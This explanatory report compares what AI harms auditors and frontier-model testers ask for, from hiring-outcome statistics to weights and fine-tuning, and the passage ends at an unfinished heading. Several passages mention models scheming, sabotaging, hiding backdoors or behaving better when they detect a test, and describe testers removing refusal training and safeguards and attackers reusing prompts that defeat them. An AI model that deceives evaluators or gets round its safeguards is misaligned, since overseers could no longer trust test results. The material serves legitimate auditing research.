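# What AI auditors ask to see: outcome data, model internals and the conflict between them

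## The two groups of auditors and the kinds of access they ask for

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. That definition covers very different work. A statistician who compares how often a hiring program rejects men and women is auditing AI, and so is a security specialist who tests whether an unreleased model can break into a practice network. Both ask for "access", but they mean different things by it. Bogen warns in *Assessing AI* (2025) that loose vocabulary in the field contributes to mismatched expectations about what an audit will deliver.

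In this report, a harms auditor examines a system in use for discrimination, error or other injury to the people it affects. A frontier tester is someone outside the developer who tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. The two groups differ in emphasis. They mostly start from different questions and so need different evidence, but some harms auditors have asked for code and models, frontier testers increasingly ask for company documents, and a few researchers work on both sides.

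### A hiring tool and an unreleased model

An auditor can check whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men by comparing selection rates. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied through the tool, and that it passed 200 of the women and 300 of the men on to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so a woman's chance of an interview was two-thirds of a man's. This calculation is easy once the auditor has outcome data, which are records of what a system decided or did, for whom, and what followed. The auditor also needs demographic labels, which give each person's race, sex, age or other group membership, as that person reported it or as someone inferred it. Both come from the employer's use of the tool, so the same software could produce a different ratio at another firm with other applicants or another cut-off score.

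New York City wrote a question of this kind into law in 2021 with Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as their case study. The law requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for disparate impact (when a practice disadvantages one group more than another) before first use and then every year. Bogen points out that an audit meant to support civil rights enforcement must establish a specific pattern of facts or show that a system's outputs have passed a set threshold. Checking whether a company has a risk management system at all requires different tools.

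There is no outcome data on whether an unreleased model could help with a cyberattack, because no customer has used it yet. Testers have to produce the evidence themselves by giving the model attack tasks and seeing how far it gets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, described how it tests frontier models in its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model works as an agent with software tools and must find an item hidden in a target computer system. AISI also runs studies with human participants to see whether people do better on a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. In spring 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5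 had become the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

When the customer version of a model refuses a request, the tester learns that the safeguards held that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. AISI therefore tests for cyber misuse with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet (*Incident Report*, 2026). Frontier testers often ask for an unfiltered endpoint, which is a connection to a model with its input and output filters off, or to a version that the developer has not trained to refuse.

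### Who the auditors are

Harms auditors come from many professions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists academics, regulators, civil society organisations, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among the outsiders who have exposed biased systems. Its lead author, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, is a computer scientist. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, whose Gender Shades audit measured how commercial face-analysis software performed on people of different sex and skin tone. Raji and colleagues write that before that audit, the US standards agency NIST had failed to measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition, and for years had overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

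Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the AI auditing field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Among the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 42% lacked access to reports of harm after deployment, 40% to the system's outputs or decisions, and 35% to its technical inputs. The last two figures represent 17 and 15 people, so their order means little.

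The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, works mostly on this side of the field. Bogen wrote *Assessing AI* for its AI Governance Lab. In September 2026, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. CDT was responding to a wave of proposals, some of which would place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

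Frontier testers are fewer, and they depend on a handful of developers. METR, a US nonprofit, measures how far AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. In an account quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC had not had the final version of the model. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning (further training of the model). Frontier testers have therefore been asking for more than chat access since this kind of testing began.

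Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models. In July 2026 it published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend). Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

### What a model is made of

Most requests from frontier testers concern the numbers inside a model. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

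A toy network scores a job applicant from years of experience, *a*, and a test mark, *b*. It computes *h* = 0.5*a* + 0.2*b*, and then the score, *s* = 2*h*. The numbers 0.5, 0.2 and 2 are its weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every applicant. Real models have billions of weights or more. Anyone who copies a model's weights and knows how they fit together can run the model.

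For an applicant with four years of experience and a mark of five, *h* = 3 and *s* = 6. The 3 is an activation, an intermediate value that the network computes on the way to its answer. The network computes its activations anew each time it runs on an input, using the same weights.

A gradient measures how fast a chosen result changes when one number in the calculation changes and the others stay fixed. For the first weight, the gradient of the score is 2*a*, which is 8 for this applicant, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the score from 6 to 6.08. An auditor can also take the gradient with respect to an input. Here, one more year of experience adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. In a large model, input gradients let a tester search systematically for inputs that push the output in a chosen direction, instead of guessing.

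Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. The trainer runs an example through the model, measures the error *L*, and moves each weight *w* a small step against its gradient:

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. After many steps, the weights have shifted and the model behaves differently. A frontier tester may fine-tune a model to undo the training that makes it refuse requests, or to make it better at using the tools a test provides. Weights, activations and gradients make up the model internals.

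### Four kinds of access

The usual vocabulary for access comes from software security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI and added a category of their own in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They used the categories to support the claim in the title, but people who disagree with that claim use them too.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to provoke a harmful answer. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations, and the amount varies. White-box access lets the auditor observe and change everything inside the model, including by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also describe a slightly weaker level, "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly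 but not copy its weights.

They add outside-the-box access, which gives the auditor information about the system's development and use, including documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor can have extensive outside-the-box access without any access to the model's internals, or the reverse.

Black-box access can be broader than the access the public gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as black-box access when a tester queries a model that has no refusals and has its safety classifiers switched off, because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. The paper sometimes also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, in black-box access. The box categories mostly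 describe how far someone can see into a model, so a harms auditor's main evidence fits them a little awkwardly. A file of last year's hiring decisions, for example, fits best under outside-the-box access, as information about the system's use.

Charnock and colleagues also treat access to the model, information about it and time to work as separate things. Developers allow auditors anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

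### Who asks for what

AISI's 2024 requests are fairly typical of what frontier testers want. AISI asked for a "helpful only" version of each model alongside the one meant for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning. METR (2024) recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best available supporting software. It called its guidelines informed guesses.

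The newest demands are for deeper access to the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) sets out a minimum that includes intermediate activations and the raw chain of thought, neither summarised nor filtered. The paper's reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how the model behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would extend the audit from the model to the whole company. Its co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research.

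| Who asks | For what | From whom | To answer which question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors of hiring tools | Outcome data and demographic labels | The employer and the tool's vendor | Did the tool reject more women? |
| Auditors in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Harm reports, decisions, technical inputs | Companies that build or use the system | Whom has the system injured, and how? |
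| Raji and colleagues | Data and AI systems, through a controlled connection | Vendors and platforms | Does the product perform as its maker claims? |
| AISI | Helpful-only version, control over safeguards, fine-tuning | The developer, ideally before release | Could the model help with a cyberattack? |
| METR | Fine-tuning, tools and supporting software | The developer | How much can the model do on its own? |
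| Apollo Research | Raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards | The developer | Does the model deceive, or behave better when it detects a test? |
| Brundage and colleagues | Model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews | The whole company | Are the company's safety and security claims true? |

The third column can be too simple when several organisations are involved. An employer may run a hiring tool that a vendor built on another company's language model, and Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an auditor may need access from several of them. The harms auditor who wants outcome data usually starts with the organisation that made the decisions, while the frontier tester goes directly to the developer.

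Several of these demands don't fit neatly into one group. Casper and colleagues presented their case for access to weights at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where *Who Audits the Auditors?* had appeared two years earlier. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, yet the team asks for deployment details and data as well as weights, and cites New York's hiring audit requirement among the rules that depend on good auditing.

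Raji and colleagues call the lack of access to data and algorithmic systems the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. They fault an audit of HireVue, a company that sells automated job assessments, because the auditors reviewed the documentation for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. At pymetrics, another company that screens job candidates, hired auditors were able to examine the code and run it on deliberately biased data.

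Harms auditors disagree about how much access they need to a system's code and methodology. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked whether bias audits should focus on disparate outcomes and treat the code and methodology as unimportant. Overall, 74% of respondents disagreed, compared with only 33% of auditors employed by the company under audit and 38% of auditors with no contractual tie to it. Each of those two groups had at most 12 members.

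## Records of decisions and of the people affected

An outcome audit compares selection rates between groups and checks whether any gap could easily be due to chance. This takes basic arithmetic and one statistical formula. Most of the difficulty lies in the file of decisions and group labels, which may leave people out or put them in the wrong group.

### From decisions to an impact ratio

Suppose a hiring tool screens 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and passes 100 from group A and 70 from group B on to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 14%. Auditors usually summarize such a gap as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Group B's ratio is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70.

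Under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is below that threshold, which gives an investigator a reason to look further. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many of the federal laws on workplace discrimination, has called it a rule of thumb.

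The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so the auditor also needs a significance test. A common one divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*A − *p*B) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B) )

Here *p*A and *p*B are the two selection rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall rate, 17%. The denominator is about 0.024, so *z* is about 2.5. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time. By convention, statisticians start to doubt that a gap is due to chance when *z* passes 1.96, which corresponds to 5%.

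The ratio and the test can give conflicting results. If each group has only 50 applicants, and 10 from group A and 7 from group B get interviews, the ratio is still 0.70 but *z* is only 0.8, and three more interviews for group B would close the gap. If each group has 50,000 applicants and the interview rates are 20% and 19%, the ratio looks acceptable at 0.95, but *z* is about 4. That gap is almost certainly real, and it means group B gets 500 fewer interviews.

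Selection rates also don't show whether the tool chose well. If 120 people in each group could do the job, and the tool picks 84 of them from group A and 60 from group B, it has wrongly rejected 30% of the capable people in group A and 50% in group B. An auditor would learn a lot from these error rates but can rarely calculate them for a hiring tool, because an employer never sees the rejected applicants at work.

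### A health score that measured spending

Medical records continue whether or not a hospital selects a patient for extra help, so an auditor can compare a health score with what happened later. Obermeyer and colleagues did this in 2019 with a widely used US algorithm that identified high-risk patients for such help. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts that the algorithm used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm systematically underestimated how much help they needed.

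Two hypothetical patients have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A score that predicts both costs perfectly still ranks the first patient higher, and an auditor who compared the predictions with later bills would find no error. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had patients' health records, which let them compare how ill Black and white patients with similar scores were.

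The researchers estimated that correcting the score would raise the share of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. They cautioned that the result might not hold elsewhere because they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

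The auditors used the scores, each patient's race, the costs and the later health records. They also had to know what the developers had built the score to predict. Weights and activations would have added little, because the problem was the choice of what to predict.

### Missing labels, and labels guessed from names

Employers often lack data on their applicants' race, which hospitals often have for their patients. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's Local Law 144, and 83% of them reported that race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants.

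Many employers do not track applicants' demographic information, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. In other fields the law restricts its collection or use. US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's race except in home lending, and European data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive information that organisations may process only on limited grounds. Applicants may also refuse to answer because they distrust the employer, with some reason. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, cite earlier research in which equal opportunity statements persuaded minority applicants to disclose information that then led to biased decisions.

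The federal government may soon collect less data as well. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending a series of reports, EEO-1 to EEO-6, in which employers and other organisations break down their workforces by race and sex. The law firm Seyfarth says this would eliminate the government's most comprehensive source of such data. The reports cover people in work, so they never supplied labels for rejected applicants. But they give employers a reason to keep records in standard categories, and New York's audit law takes its categories from the EEO-1.

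When labels are missing, an auditor can try to infer them. The standard US method for race combines surname and address, using census tables that show the racial make-up of people with each common surname and where members of each racial group live. In a simplified example with two groups, 70% of people with a certain surname are Black and 30% are white. An applicant with that name lives in a district that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The auditor multiplies 0.7 by 1 and 0.3 by 4, which gives 0.7 and 1.2, and divides each by their total. Adding the address lowers the probability that the applicant is Black from 70% to 37% and raises the probability that the applicant is white from 30% to 63%.

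The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. The auditor can then label the applicant white, or add 0.37 to the total for Black applicants and 0.63 to the total for white applicants. Auditors usually infer sex from first names.

Even fairly good guesses about group membership can hide a gap between groups. In the hiring example, suppose the inferred label is wrong for 20% of each group. The auditor's "group A" then contains 400 real members and 100 people from group B. If the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, 80 of the 400 and 14 of the 100 got an interview, for a total of 94 out of 500, or 18.8%. The apparent rate for group B is 15.2%. The impact ratio rises to 0.81 and *z* falls to 1.5, so the tool now seems to pass, although its decisions have not changed.

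An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this. When the groups are the same size and the errors are random, an error rate of *e* multiplies the measured gap by 1 − 2*e*, which here shrinks it from 6 percentage points to 3.6. Dividing 3.6 by 0.6 recovers the original 6. But the auditor needs self-reported labels for at least a sample of the applicants to learn the error rate.

Errors in labels based on addresses are unlikely to be random. A member of group B who lives among members of group A is easy to mislabel, and may have had similar schooling to those neighbours and so do better with the tool. Suppose the tool selected 20% of the mislabelled members of group B and 14% of the mislabelled members of group A. The totals for the real groups stay at 70 and 100, but the apparent gap is now larger than the true one.

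| Labels | Apparent group A selected | Apparent group B selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 of 500 (20.0%) | 70 of 500 (14.0%) | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 20% wrong, unrelated to decisions | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 76 of 500 (15.2%) | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 20% wrong, related to decisions | 106 of 500 (21.2%) | 64 of 500 (12.8%) | 0.60 | 3.5 |

Gerchick and colleagues avoid guessing anyone's group and calculate how far the missing people could move the result. If *x* applicants have no label, they suppose that all of them belong to the group in question. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

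selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

If the hiring tool had 100 more applicants without labels, group B's rate could be anywhere from 70/600 to 170/600. If group A's rate stayed at 20%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.42.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8 if all the unlabelled applicants belonged to one group, which they do not think is likely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones.

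The employer usually knows what the tool decided about applicants who gave no label, and this narrows the range considerably. If the tool selected 17 of the 100 unlabelled applicants, then at worst all 83 rejected applicants belonged to group B and at best all 17 selected ones did, so the impact ratio must lie between 0.60 and 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for unlabelled applicants, which Local Law 144 does not require. Other methods calculate rates from encrypted or deliberately blurred labels, but they still require someone to have collected the labels.

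### What employers published under Local Law 144

New York's law has tested outcome audits on a larger scale than any voluntary scheme. It took effect in July 2023 and requires employers to post a summary of each year's audit, with impact ratios by race, sex and the two combined, but it sets no pass mark. It applies only when an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool slightly differently and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets these conditions.

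In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional work.

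These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

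An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published ratio could cost far more. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors in the companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. This is what one would expect if employers had held back bad audits, though it does not prove that they did.

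Gerchick and colleagues, however, searched until November 2024 and found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their 116 audits. The two findings can be reconciled because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, so the nine low ratios could be spread over as many as nine reports. Some low ratios will also turn up by chance when an audit compares many small groups with whichever group did best. Among the 116 audits, none of the low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone. About two-fifths of the sets of results with a low ratio showed a non-white group selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

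The quality of the data is a more serious problem than the number of low ratios. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real decisions for a meaningful analysis, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these audits, applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results could not measure how the tool treats people. Most reports used real decisions, but the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues suspect that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools included results from the same analyses.

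For tools that give scores, the law requires audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, made up of 12% of group A and 8% of group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.67. The published audit would be accurate but would not show this gap.

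Cen and Alur note that the law does not specify how auditors get access to the tool or what evidence they should collect. It also lets an audit leave out data from certain periods as long as the audit discloses the choice. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the audits lacked demographic labels for the vast majority of applicants.

### Enforcement since 2023

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that it was ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department found one problem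 in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

Reviewers could find those 17 problems in public documents, so the review is better evidence of how the city checks paperwork than of how the tools treat applicants. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would give it more direct evidence of the tools' decisions.

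The department also has more resources than it did then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects more investigations built on data and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The New York City Council (2026) has separately ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. But stronger enforcement would not widen the law's scope, which CDT judges too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

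The federal government is abandoning the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department argues that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

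The EEOC plans to rescind them too. It sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the legal argument, contending that the Office of Legal Counsel misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. The abstract of their essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

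Auditors still calculate impact ratios the same way, and New York employers must still publish theirs. But if the EEOC stops bringing disparate impact cases, employers may have less to fear from publishing a low ratio and less reason to fix the tool that produced it. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep analysing their decisions for adverse impact.

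### What the records leave out

An impact ratio shows that a gap exists but not what caused it. In the worked example, the tool selected 100 people from group A and 70 from group B. Suppose the applications were for two jobs, and the tool selected 30% of applicants for the first and 10% for the second, regardless of group. If 250 members of group A applied for each job, the group would get 75 + 25 = 100 interviews. If 100 members of group B applied for the first job and 400 for the second, the group would get 30 + 40 = 70. The impact ratio would still be 0.70, even though the tool selected both groups at the same rate within each job.

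This might not clear the employer, because its recruiters could have steered group B towards the job with fewer openings. But the employer would then need to change its recruitment, because adjusting the tool would not fix the problem. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for in 62% of the audits they collected, so readers of those audits could not make this comparison. To isolate the tool's contribution, an auditor would want to change one detail of an application and run it again, which requires access to the tool as well as its past decisions.

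People who never applied do not appear in the file. If an employer's advertising brings in 500 men and 50 women, and the tool selects 20% of each, the impact ratio is a perfect 1 even though the interview list contains 100 men and 10 women. Local Law 144 could add to this omission. Wright and colleagues explain that the law relies partly on job seekers avoiding employers whose tools look biased, and those who do will be missing from the next audit.

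Audit results leave out some of the people in the data. New York's law requires ratios for race and sex only, although employers have also long discriminated by age, disability and pregnancy when hiring. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case over algorithmic hiring bias, against an employer whose system had automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to New York's requirements would not have tested for age bias. The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

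A file of past decisions is also a weak guide to rare events. If 10,000 recorded uses of a system include no serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Over a million uses, that would mean about 300 accidents. This estimate assumes that the system, its users and the way they use it stay the same. If the vendor updates the model, that assumption may no longer hold, and the auditor would have to wait for new records or find a way to test the new version directly.

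## Tests that only send inputs and read outputs

An auditor who can send questions to a system can test it without waiting for records to accumulate. The auditor can write inputs describing two job applicants who are identical except for their names, or set a task that no customer has tried yet. Both kinds of test need only black-box access.

### Résumés that differ only in a name

A paired test sends a system two inputs that differ in one detail and compares the answers. Economists developed it to study employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters ran a larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, and found a callback gap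 of 1.6 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on hiring decisions. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the US and made up four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

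In most pairs a model gives both applicants the same answer, so the evidence comes from the pairs it splits. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, split 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the white name in 953 of them and only to the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, in which *b* and *c* are the two counts of split pairs:

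χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models that completed the test for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

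The auditors chose the names themselves, so they did not need anyone's demographic labels and avoided the missing data that spoiled so many of New York's published audits. But they tested models with one short prompt, whereas an employer's hiring tool adds its own instructions, cut-offs and other software. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview, using 332,044 job postings. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. An employer could not tell from either study which group its own tool favours.

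### Tasks that a model may or may not manage

Testers of frontier models use the same access to find out whether a model can do something at all. The tester sends a task, and the model replies with an answer or a command. If it sends a command, the tester's software runs it and returns the output as the next input. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of attempts. AISI's capture-the-flag exercises work this way. Testers usually report the share of tasks the model solved.

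A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 90% of the time. With ten attempts the chance of missing it falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and with 50 attempts to about 0.5%. An attacker can usually keep trying, so a tester who allows one attempt per task will understate the danger. A model may also fail because the tester gave it poor tools or because it refused the task. Refusals are why frontier testers ask for unfiltered endpoints.

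### The case for query access as a minimum

Cen and Alur reach their view by comparing what an auditor could learn from different parts of an AI system. Training data can reveal that a group is missing or that a company was careless. The training procedure can reveal a bad design choice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking software gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. A model's structure, without its weights, shows how the parts fit together. When X released the structure of its recommendation system, the public could see that about half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user did not follow.

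An auditor can't tell how a finished system behaves from its training data, training procedure or model structure alone. Each can produce many different models, depending on other training choices, and those models may differ in accuracy or fairness. Only examining the trained model avoids this problem, and the least intrusive way to do that is to query it. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

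Tests that only send inputs and read outputs also let an auditor check how a system handles situations that have not yet arisen, including before release. They do not depend on how the system works inside, so a regulator can run the same tests on a simple scoring formula and a large language model, and repeat them after the company has rebuilt either one.

The word "minimum" is a little strong for harms auditors, because the researchers who found the flaw in the health score worked from past records and did not have to invent patients. Cen and Alur would probably accept this, since they also count observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to applicants as black-box access. They accept, too, that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how often audits need it. Cen and Alur think full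 access is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that must work on many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues think, for several reasons, that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much.

### Too many inputs to try

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, a number with 470 digits. Casper and colleagues argue that testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and will miss failures that ordinary tests do not trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was a string of eight lower-case letters would have about 209 billion strings to try.

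The number of possible inputs matters far less when the auditor wants an average. A pollster needs about the same sample size for a large country as for a small one. Likewise, Gao and colleagues could place GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many résumés could be written. The number of possible inputs is therefore mostly not a problem for a harms auditor who measures a common outcome with a good sample.

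Rare failures are as hard to rule out with queries as with a file of past decisions. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from real use and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

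For 3,000 trials, *p* is about 0.1%, which still allows 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. The tester would need about three million trials without a failure to lower that maximum to 100.

The weight of a clean result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, ten clean trials do not overturn that presumption, even though a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass ten trials 99% of the time. The company then has no reason to hand over more evidence. If the auditor instead presumes that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean trials to overturn the presumption, so it has an incentive to help the auditor collect them.

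The calculation holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose the tester writes all 3,000 in English, but 1% of real requests are in a language in which the system fails 20% of the time. Then 100 million uses would include 200,000 failures in that language, twice the supposed ceiling, and the tester would have seen none of them. A tester without usage logs cannot check for this mismatch. Cen and Alur make a similar point about New York's hiring law, where the main thing an auditor needs besides queries is the mix of applicants to test on.

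Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Someone who finds one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how long a determined person would need to find one. The size of the input space is therefore a more serious problem for frontier testers than for most harms auditors. Deeper access helps, but perhaps less for language models than for image software. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with those that use gradients, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective.

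### A filter and a model tested as one

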